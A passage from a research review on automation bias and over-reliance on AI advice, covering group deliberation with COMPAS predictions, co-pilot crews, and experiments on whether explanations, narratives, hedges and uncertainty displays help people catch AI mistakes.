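In the chat logs, some groups opened with the AI's advice. One group's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction", and in another a member began by briefly summarising the defendant's record and the AI's answer. Each discussion started with an automatic message stating the recommendation, which encouraged this. People may have taken that answer as their starting point and adjusted too little from it. But individuals also saw the prediction first, and Chiang and colleagues could not tell whether discussion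 strengthens or weakens this anchoring.

The AI gave no reasons for its advice, but group members supplied their own. One participant who agreed with the AI cited "No prior charges, female, and white". A group can therefore form a rationale for AI advice even when the designers withhold one, and that rationale may be unrelated to how the algorithm reached its answer.

Other members formed a view from the profile and then cited the AI in support. One pointed out that a defendant had stayed out of trouble for 42 years and added, "Also the machine agrees". Citing the AI this way gives a speaker something like an extra vote in a group of three. Some groups never mentioned the AI, while others discussed whether to trust it, recalling its mistakes in the practice round.

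The AI also served as a tiebreaker. One group had to judge whether a man who had stolen a car would reoffend. The first member thought he might but wasn't sure, and the second thought he wouldn't. The third agreed with the first about the seriousness of the crime, then noticed they were stuck and proposed, "let's just go with the machine". The first member replied, "I'll go with what you guys think," though nobody had given a reason to think the machine was right about this man.

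Using the AI to break ties can greatly increase how often a group follows it. Suppose two people each lean towards the AI's answer in 60% of cases, independently. Both lean towards it in 36% of cases, and they disagree in 48%. If they resolve every disagreement by going with the AI, they will follow it in 84% of cases, although neither trusts it any more than before. Almost half the groups in the experiment were pairs, where any disagreement is a deadlock. The groups also could not record a split decision, ask for more information or postpone the case, as a real committee might.

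Groups could still reject the advice when someone had a clear objection. In one chat, the first member wrote that the case "could go either way" and that the machine predicted the defendant would reoffend. A second member disagreed, because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first dated from his youth. The other two accepted this at once, so quick agreement can follow a human argument as easily as an AI recommendation. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's answer when their members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member disagrees strongly. If so, a group needs at least one confident dissenter. The same team gave that role to an AI devil's advocate in 2024.

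The confidence ratings fit this account. When participants correctly overruled the AI, group members' confidence averaged 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. Only individuals were less confident whenever they disagreed with the AI. The difference between groups and individuals was barely statistically significant, and part of it may have arisen because groups overruled the AI less often, perhaps mainly when its mistake was obvious.

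Other evidence also suggests that groups did not simply copy the AI. In the main experiment's cases, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 11.1% of the White ones. Groups relied more on COMPAS than individuals did, yet their accuracy differed less by race. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on White ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points.

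### Whether diverse groups resist the advice

A few days before the main experiment, every participant judged eight other defendants without AI. Chiang and colleagues used these answers to work out how much each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. They classed a group as highly diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposite directions on race, charge or both.

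Thirteen groups met this definition of diversity. They matched the AI in 60% of their decisions, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but were no more accurate. They also treated defendants who differed only in race less equally, tending to predict a lower risk for the Black defendant than for the White one.

This result fits poorly with the tiebreaker explanation. If disagreement makes groups follow the AI, the groups with the most varied views should have followed it most. Perhaps groups whose members held opposite views were more likely to include someone who firmly rejected the AI's answer. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since there were only 13 diverse groups and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

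The larger comparison has limits that matter more for real committees. The group members were anonymous strangers who had no expertise in criminal justice and would never work together again. They had little reason to protect a relationship, which might make dissent easier, but they also had no reputation to lose by being careless. The task was hard and the AI was weak, so members often had no firm opinion with which to resist its advice. Everyone also saw the same eight details, so the groups lacked one of the main advantages they usually have over individuals, which is that members can contribute facts the others don't know.

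### When someone else can do the checking

Psychologists had studied a similar question in aviation much earlier: whether a second crew member affects automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Two people might notice more than one, but each might also relax because the other is there.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students operated a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and the rest in crews of two. The pilot used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. Crews also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told everyone that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

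The aid failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events (errors of omission) and followed 3.25 of the false instructions (errors of commission), even though they could have detected each false instruction by glancing at the instruments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that crews and solo participants were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

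Two careful and independent checkers should have done much better. If each had a 54% chance of accepting a false instruction, and either could stop the crew from following it, both would accept only 29% of the false instructions, or fewer than two of the six.

Skitka also tested three remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each message made no difference, and neither did telling participants that they must check every instruction. Training that explained the two types of error they were likely to make reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors.

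However, co-pilots were only a partial second check, because they had other work to do. They were supposed to monitor the same instruments as the pilot while solving up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Only the pilot pressed the buttons. The pair did not have to agree on anything, which may explain why crews did no worse than individuals, while groups in the reoffending task did worse than individuals when the AI was wrong. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in professional pilots in a related simulation, but that study had no one-person crews for comparison.

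A newer study, *Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026), followed 96 students in a university data analysis course through three individual and three team assignments. After each one, students reported whether they had used a language model and how they had checked its output. They used the models on 84% of individual assignments and 64% of team assignments. Those who used them also checked the output less in teams. The share who ran tests on it fell from 59.5% to 20.5%, and the share who checked nothing rose from 3.7% to 8.1%.

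Nizamani and colleagues suggest that students in a team assume someone else will catch the errors. That may be true, but dividing the work sensibly would produce similar figures. If one member of a four-person team tests all the code, only a quarter of the team will report running tests, even though all the code has been tested. The researchers did not count how many errors remained.

The exact size of the drop is also uncertain. The first team assignment was a planning exercise with no code to test, and all the answers were self-reported. The paper also gives two figures for testing in individual work, 33.2% and 54.6%, depending on how the researchers counted students who chose several methods. The study suggests that people may check language models less carefully in teams, but unlike Chiang and colleagues, the researchers did not give individuals and groups the same advice on the same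 task.

### Reading explanations alone and together

Schmude and colleagues gave groups an AI explanation to read, which none of these experiments did, but their participants were judging the AI system itself rather than using its advice. The researchers asked 43 people without technical training whether Austria's employment agency should use an algorithm that scores job-seekers' chances of finding work. Twelve worked individually with an interviewer, and the other 31 worked in eight groups of three to five.

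The explanations came on 36 sheets of paper, each with a question and a short answer. They covered the system's data, its calculations, how counsellors would use it, and why the agency wanted it. Participants started with four basic sheets and could ask for more detailed ones. They used the sheets to answer four factual questions about a fictional job-seeker, such as whether he could appeal against the system's decision. The groups then had ten minutes to agree on whether the agency should introduce the system.

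Individuals read more thoroughly than group members. They asked for at least as many sheets as whole groups did, and some read an entire category at once, which group members almost never did. They answered about three of the four questions correctly on average, compared with about two for group members. Many individuals calculated the job-seeker's exact score, while every group only estimated it.

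Part of this advantage may come from the study's design. Individuals had 20 minutes to read and 20 minutes for the questions, while groups had 15 minutes for each because they needed the rest for their joint decision. Eleven of the twelve individuals had a university education, compared with about half of the group members. Schmude and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the individuals mainly with group members who had similar education.

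Groups heard other people's arguments, which individuals said they missed. In one group, a member who had initially supported the system read how it weighted personal characteristics, and objected that it favoured men over women and counted care duties only against women. Three of the group's four members had started in favour, and all three changed their minds. In this case, one member found a specific fact in the explanation and shared it with the others in discussion. But Schmude and colleagues note that this member had a lot of influence, and wonder what would have happened if he or she had argued for the system.

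Another group, made up of four retired volunteers, moved in the opposite direction. Only one member supported the system at first. The group paid little attention to the sheets about how the system weighted people's characteristics. One member said AI was coming whether they liked it or not, and the group quickly approved the system. One member explained that this was "not because I've changed my mind" but because the group needed a solution. Another voted yes while "leaning towards 'no'". Schmude and colleagues see signs of groupthink here but hesitate to use the term, because members voiced their doubts openly and did not believe they all agreed.

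Participants recorded their own decisions on anonymous ballots before the explanations and again after the group's vote. All four retired volunteers wrote "yes" at the end, which matched what they had told the group. The widest gap between public and private views was in a group of five job-seekers, who jointly rejected the system even though three of them then voted for it privately. This group had struggled with the explanations and talked little, and one member said that "everything has already been said". Some of the gap may exist because groups could attach conditions to their decision, while the ballots allowed only yes or no. Even so, a short discussion with no stated doubts may be more worrying than one in which members openly express many.

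Some groups worked much better. In one, five job trainers and colleagues who knew and trusted one another found the relevant sheets together and answered all four questions correctly, although they estimated the score instead of calculating it. Groups whose members stopped trying to work together also stopped trying to use the explanations.

### Teams that know more than the algorithm

In a large field trial, professional teams used an algorithm without simply following it. *A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied social workers in an American county who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about five met each weekday morning, looked up what the agency knew about each family, and had only minutes to decide. For a random selection of the 4,681 cases, they could also consult an algorithm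 that rated, from 1 to 20, the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years.

Teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where they had access to it. They shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the tool than among the others.

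Notes that teams wrote during their discussions suggest that this happened because, with the tool, they paid more attention to information the algorithm did not use, such as the family's structure and recent changes in its circumstances. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history and let them consider the current report. The greatest improvements came in complicated cases, including those where workers said they were uncertain.

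Unlike the online groups, these teams had professional experience, knew facts that the algorithm did not, and understood what information went into the score. The score also gave a level of risk without recommending a decision, so a divided team had no recommended answer to fall back on.

The trial compared teams that had the tool with teams that did not, and no one worked alone, so it can't show that teams scrutinised the score more than a single social worker would have. Larger teams got fairer results with the tool, but the agency did not assign workers to teams at random, so team size may not be the reason. Grimon and Mills also cite a trial of a similar tool at another agency, where teams spent slightly less time in discussion. Those teams may have agreed too soon, or they may only have spent less time searching through old records.

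## Do explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes?

COMPAS gave no reasons for its predictions, so a group that doubted one could only reread the defendant's file. An explanation would have given the group something more specific to check, but it might also have made the advice more convincing. The main evidence on which of these happens comes from people deciding alone, so it may not apply to groups.

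### Following the advice more, right or wrong

By 2021, several papers had reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these experiments the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people told fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that made people copy such an AI more often would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them recognize when the AI was wrong.

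Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of the words in a review that had influenced the AI most or a written argument for an answer to an LSAT question.

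People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. But explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

A pilot study of 150 people, using beer reviews, also tested a format close to the for-and-against one that Miller later proposed. One group saw highlights only for the AI's answer, and another saw highlights for both possible answers in different colours. The second group was less inclined to follow the AI's mistakes but also less accurate overall.

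### Explanations in medical diagnosis

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. The AI was right in 73% of cases, and there explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. In the other 27%, explanations lowered it by 4.9 points. The overall effect is therefore:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points

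For a hospital that keeps doctors in the process to catch the AI's mistakes, the loss of 4.9 points matters more than this total. The gain would disappear if the two effects stayed the same but the AI were right in only 44% of cases.

Khanna and colleagues blame the AI's explanations, which were equally persuasive whether its recommendation was right or wrong. The students acted as though the AI with explanations was 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was.

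Other medical experiments have found that explanations do harm when the AI is wrong, but their results differ on how much explanations help when it is right. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Students who read misleading explanations also couldn't rely on their confidence to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

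Expertise seems to offer some protection against misleading explanations. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 gave nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, reports that a persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right, and that the effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. But clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without any explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

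### Screening ideas at MIT Solve

The experiment closest to the work of a grant panel took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social entrepreneurs. Its staff screen applications against five criteria before outside judges see them. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues asked 228 people to screen 48 real submissions to a 2024 challenge on health equity. Of the participants, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, and the other 156 were mostly business students.

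GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission on each criterion. Screeners worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with only a recommendation, or with a recommendation and a narrative explanation of around 200 words per criterion. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each submission, so anyone who read several narratives carefully had little time left to read the submission.

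| | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Matched when the AI said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Matched when the AI said fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Submissions passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Screeners without AI never saw its recommendations, so any agreement with them was coincidental. Most of the AI's influence came from the recommendation alone. Adding the narrative changed the overall figures little, but it did affect one type of decision.

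MIT Solve's staff regard three of the criteria as objective, such as whether the applicants have at least a prototype, and the other two as subjective, such as whether the submission is good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time. When the AI rejected a submission on objective grounds, screeners followed it about equally often with and without a narrative. The narrative mattered much more when the AI rejected submissions on subjective grounds. Without AI, screeners rejected only 24% of these submissions. A recommendation alone raised this by 20 percentage points, and one with a narrative raised it by 32. Experts were as easily swayed as the other screeners.

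Lane and colleagues used mouse clicks to get some idea of how people used the narratives. Among screeners who had a narrative for an objective rejection, those who clicked around the application more often were more likely to overrule the AI. They may have checked the AI's claims and found them unconvincing, or they may have disagreed from the start and looked for support. For subjective rejections, screeners who clicked more were more likely to reject the application, but only when they had no narrative. Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only a "fail" searched the application for the reason, while those with a narrative felt no need to.

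Nobody knows which of the 48 ideas would have succeeded, so the researchers judged decisions against outside judges' ratings. An AI mistake in this experiment therefore means a disagreement with those judges. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* reports that screeners given bare recommendations chose better submissions than those given narratives and those without AI. In their 2025 conference paper, which covers 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues report that people screened better with either form of AI help than without AI, but that narratives were no better than bare recommendations. They also warn that narratives may lead people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

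A later revision is less favourable to narratives. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade press article, quotes the revision as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions and narratives did not. According to Wright, narratives suppressed "productive overrides", in which someone correctly rejects a flawed recommendation, and led screeners to reject more submissions that the expert panel thought should have advanced. The versions differ on whether a recommendation with a narrative is better than no AI, but none found that adding a narrative improved decisions.

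The AI's strictness probably made this worse. It passed only 42% of submissions, partly because the researchers required a score of 75% on every criterion, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". Narratives had no extra influence when the AI recommended passing a submission, so they might have done less harm with a more lenient AI.

These results support De Freitas and colleagues' proposal to withhold rationales when panels screen ideas. They don't show what would happen if screeners had longer to read, or if the narrative also made the case for passing.

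### Making the narrative more persuasive

If fluent explanations mislead people, more persuasive ones might mislead them more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Half used details such as age, education and marital status to predict whether a person earned more than a certain income. The other half predicted whether a secondary school student would pass a course.

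All participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right for roughly 67% to 76% of the people described, depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a narrative that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The narrative appeared word by word to encourage people to read it. After each of their 20 decisions, participants found out whether they had been right.

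Accuracy did not change significantly as the narratives became more persuasive, although the researchers had predicted it would fall. People followed the AI more often when they had a neutral narrative than when they saw only the prediction. The somewhat persuasive narrative had a similar but less certain effect. The extremely persuasive one, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, increased reliance less, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

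Marusich and colleagues then separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction had some ability to tell the two apart, following right predictions more often than wrong ones. With narratives, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy.

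The two results are consistent. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a narrative makes people follow it five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rises by only two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which researchers could easily miss in an experiment.

A narrative may also affect people's confidence without helping them decide. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) studied narratives in which a language model put SHAP values into ordinary prose. The narratives produced no detectable gain in accuracy, but people's confidence shifted regardless of what the narratives contained. The researchers think readers treated fluent writing as a sign of credibility and did not check it against the underlying values.

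### Where explanations have helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the strongest contrary result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten difficult LSAT questions each, with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that six of those answers were right and four were wrong. Twenty students saw only the answers. The rest also saw either the AI's probability for each option, an explanation by a human expert, or an explanation by ChatGPT-5.

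| | Answer only | Probabilities | Expert's explanation | ChatGPT-5's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations did much better than everyone else and were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. They were better both at accepting the AI's right answers and at rejecting its wrong ones. But in the experiments by Bansal, Marusich and Khanna and their colleagues, explanations that led people to accept more right answers also led them to accept more wrong ones.

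Most of the improvement still came from accepting good advice. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanation scored 24 percentage points higher than those who saw only the answer. Accepting right answers more often accounts for 16 of these points (0.6 × 26.7), and handling wrong ones better accounts for the other eight (0.4 × 20). When the AI was wrong, students with the explanation still failed to find the right answer more than half the time. Some of those failures may not have been over-reliance, because the questions had several options and a student could reject the AI's answer and choose another wrong one.

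The evidence that explanations helped students catch mistakes is weaker than the evidence that they raised accuracy. With 20 students and four wrong answers each, the comparison is between 38 successes out of 80 and 22 out of 80. Cohen and colleagues also report exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

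The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. In an experiment with 100 students, people without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to more than half, but adding a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the right answer only 16.2% of the time. This was the lowest rate of any AI condition, although the differences could be due to chance.

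A smaller experiment with 27 students separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of an explanation. The students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their minds each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after seeing the answer, while their confidence hardly changed. After seeing the explanation, they were more confident but no more accurate, at 48.8%.

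A field experiment in lending also suggests that explanations can help. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher describes varying whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Those who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. They noticed when the highlighted factors seemed inconsistent with one another. The interview does not give the size of the effect.

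### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

People may check an AI's answer only when it is worth the effort, which could explain these mixed results. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review of research on people working with AI, contrasts evidence that explanations increase over-reliance with a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues that found situations in which explanations reduce it. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat over-reliance as the result of people weighing effort against benefits. Explanations help when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task without it.

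Suppose Ruth, the accountant on the grant panel, must decide whether a budget is sound. The AI's answer is yes, but she knows that 30% of its answers are wrong. To her, a mistake is as bad as 20 minutes of extra work, so she would spend up to six minutes to avoid a 30% chance of one (0.3 × 20). Suppose also that she would catch any mistake by either going through the budget herself or checking the AI's explanation.

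| Time to do the task | Time to check the explanation | Ruth's best choice without an explanation | Ruth's best choice with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | Accept the AI's answer | Check the explanation |
| 10 minutes | 9 minutes | Accept the AI's answer | Accept the AI's answer |
| 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Do the task | Check the explanation |

The explanation prevents over-reliance only in the first row. In the second, Ruth would take too long to check it, and in the third, it saves her a minute on a budget she would have examined anyway.

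A persuasive explanation can also make her less careful. If it convinces her that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, avoiding a mistake seems worth only one minute of her time, so she won't spend two minutes checking. In the third row, she would have done the task herself without the explanation, so she would now catch fewer mistakes. A fluent explanation could therefore increase over-reliance even among people who weigh effort against risk sensibly.

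The table below compares this account with the experiments. The middle column is a judgement about each task, because the researchers did not measure how much effort checking took.

| Task | What a reader could check | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions, Cohen and colleagues | Each step of the argument against the question | More of the AI's mistakes caught |
| Visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues | A description in words against a picture, which takes effort | No significant change |
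| Incomes and course results, Marusich and colleagues | The facts about a person, but not whether they decide the outcome | More wrong predictions followed |
| Submissions rejected on objective grounds, Lane and colleagues | The AI's claims against the application | No significant change in reliance |
| Submissions rejected on subjective grounds, Lane and colleagues | Very little, since quality is a matter of opinion | More rejections followed |
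| Loans, ASU News | Whether the factors are consistent with one another | Better-chosen overrides |

The findings mostly fit this account. The MIT Solve comparison is the most useful because the same people read narratives by the same AI under the same time limit. The narratives increased reliance only where there was little to check. The role of medical expertise also fits, since a novice may be unable to check an explanation of a diagnosis with reasonable effort, while an experienced clinician can often judge the case directly and has less to gain from an explanation.

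The LSAT results are harder to explain by whether readers could check an explanation. The expert explanations in Cohen and colleagues' 2026 experiment came from Bansal and colleagues' 2021 study, and readers could check them against the question just as they could check ChatGPT-5's. Yet the expert explanations helped much less than ChatGPT-5's, and in the 2021 study, explanations for LSAT questions brought no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence. Perhaps ChatGPT-5's explanations were easier to follow. Students rated their clarity 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the experts'. If clarity made the difference, it helped people check an argument here, whereas Nguyen expects it to make them stop thinking too soon.

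Incentives may also matter. Cohen and colleagues paid students for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to check, while Marusich and colleagues paid everyone the same five dollars. Incentives can't explain why explanations helped with the LSAT questions but not with the visual puzzles, because the payment was the same for both. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems, but they note that the experiments also used different AI models, so they can't isolate the cause.

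A better test would keep the AI's recommendations the same and vary only how long it takes to verify the explanation. For example, one version could cite the exact passage in an application that supports each claim, and another could make the same claims without citations. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, people should catch more mistakes with the first version, especially when the application is long.

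### When a whole group reads the same rationale

The experiments by Bansal, Lane, Marusich, Cohen and their colleagues all tested people who decided alone, so applying the results to groups is an inference. The main reason for concern is that group members usually all read the same rationale, so a flaw that deceives one of them is likely to deceive the others.

Under MIT Solve's normal procedure, two people screen each submission independently and meet only if they disagree. The table below estimates how this could affect what pairs do with submissions that the AI rejected on subjective grounds. It uses the average rejection rates from the experiment and assumes that the two screeners' decisions are independent.

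| | One screener rejects | Both reject, so they don't meet | They disagree and meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | 6% | 36% |
| Bare recommendation | 44% | 19% | 49% |
| Recommendation with narrative | 56% | 31% | 49% |

With the narrative, both screeners would reject nearly a third of these submissions without any discussion, about five times as many as without AI. Pairs would also disagree more often, and so hold more meetings, because screeners who would pass most of the submissions without AI would now be almost evenly split. But these figures rest on the generous assumption that the two screeners judge independently. A narrative that convinces one screener will probably convince the other too, so there would be more unanimous rejections and fewer meetings than the table suggests.

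Groups might also benefit more than individuals from explanations that are easy to check. In the LSAT experiment, students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanation found the right answer in 47.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Suppose three such students worked together, and any one who found the answer could prove it to the others. If they noticed mistakes independently, the group would succeed 85.5% of the time (1 − 0.525³), compared with 61.9% for three students who saw only the AI's answer. But if the explanations misled all three in the same cases, the group would do no better than one student, at 47.5%. The benefit of discussion depends on members noticing different mistakes, and it would be smaller for questions where nobody can prove an answer.

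Sharing the work of checking could help, because one member can check an explanation for the whole group, which reduces the work per person. But if Ruth thinks there is a 75% chance that Nadia or Omar will catch any mistake, checking is worth only a minute and a half to her instead of six. That is less than the two minutes it takes, so she won't do it. If the other two reason in the same way, nobody checks. The students in Nizamani and colleagues' study may have made a similar calculation when they tested AI output less often in teams.

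Even a group that checked an AI's whole explanation would miss some mistakes, because the explanation can leave out relevant facts. Nadia could have verified every reason the AI gave for rejecting the water sensor project without learning what Omar knew about the batteries.

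## Does showing uncertainty or disagreement weaken the pull to agree?

Even an accurate explanation may give readers no reason to hesitate. Designers have tried to give them one by showing how unsure the AI is, presenting the evidence against its recommendation as well as for it, or showing that another AI reached a different answer. Each should make someone who doubts the AI look more reasonable to colleagues. So far, the experiments on these designs have tested people who decide alone. They can show whether a design reduces the influence of the AI's advice, but not whether it helps anyone speak up in a meeting.

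### Stating uncertainty

How an AI words its answers strongly affects whether people rely on them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". A hedge should therefore stop people from accepting an answer automatically and ideally prompt them to look for better evidence.

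Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether expressing uncertainty weakens the pull to agree with an AI. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people don't know the answer to and can't settle with a quick web search. Some worked without AI. The others saw answers the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, four right and four wrong. For two groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" of some answers with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

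| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Right overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Right when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from questions the AI got wrong. Even so, people who saw hedges did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

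Part of the benefit probably came from people checking hedged answers more often. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Such checking would help a committee, because a member who looks something up brings new information to the discussion.

Hedges also had a cost, which the group averages hide. When the AI was right, people who saw impersonal hedges answered 94.8% of the unhedged questions correctly but only 83.1% of the hedged ones, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, a gain of 15.2 points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected effect of hedging it is therefore:

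(1 − p) × 15.2 − p × 11.7

Hedging improves accuracy only if the answer is less than about 57% likely to be right. Hedging an answer that is 80% likely to be right would lower accuracy by about six points. First-person hedges lowered accuracy less when the answer was right, so their break-even point is roughly 70%. These estimates come from only eight questions, but they suggest that an AI that is usually right should hedge only the answers most likely to be wrong.

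Designers may have another reason to avoid hedges. People who saw the first-person version were less willing to use the system again, and one complained that it was "very non-committal".

Newer studies have been less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, again half right and half wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups saw the same answers with one of these additions:

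- a bar showing how uncertain the AI was about the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments supporting and attacking the answer, each with its own level of uncertainty
- red shading on individual words, darker where the AI had given the word a lower probability

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, and shading words made people agree with the AI more. A word's probability is a poor sign of whether a claim is true, since it may be low only because a synonym would fit as well. The bar and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also searched the internet and checked the AI's links less often. Villavicencio and colleagues think these people relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead, which is risky because language models are often confident when they are wrong.

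*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a test in which 400 people answered LSAT questions and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after making poor decisions about whether to trust the AI.

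A committee member who has noticed a problem could cite the AI's stated uncertainty to support an objection, but a display that makes everyone less confident might also weaken that objection. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because the participants worked alone.

### Evidence for and against

When an AI hedges, the panel learns that its advice may be wrong but not why. To address this, Miller proposes that the AI give evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the user. The two experiments that tested this proposal most directly had conflicting results.

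Le and colleagues, in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), asked people how likely it was that a house's price was low, medium or high. Some received a recommendation, some an explanation without a recommendation, and some the evidence for and against each price range. According to Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, the last group thought about the evidence and made better decisions without taking longer.

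Kornowicz then ran a different test in which participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Each participant worked in one of five conditions: no AI, a recommended probability, the evidence on both sides, both the recommendation and the evidence, or two buttons that revealed the evidence for and against. The buttons represented Miller's idea because users decided what to look at.

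Kornowicz measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. An answer of 80% scores 0.04 (0.2²) if the person earns more than the median and 0.64 (0.8²) if not. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, which earned no bonus, while a perfect score earned £6.

Miller's design did not significantly improve performance, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. Several differences might explain why Le and colleagues had more success. They showed some evidence from the start, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. Their task also involved only six facts about each house, which are easier to weigh than 20 about a person. And to keep the reward for each decision high, Kornowicz had participants make only four, so luck had a large effect on each person's score.

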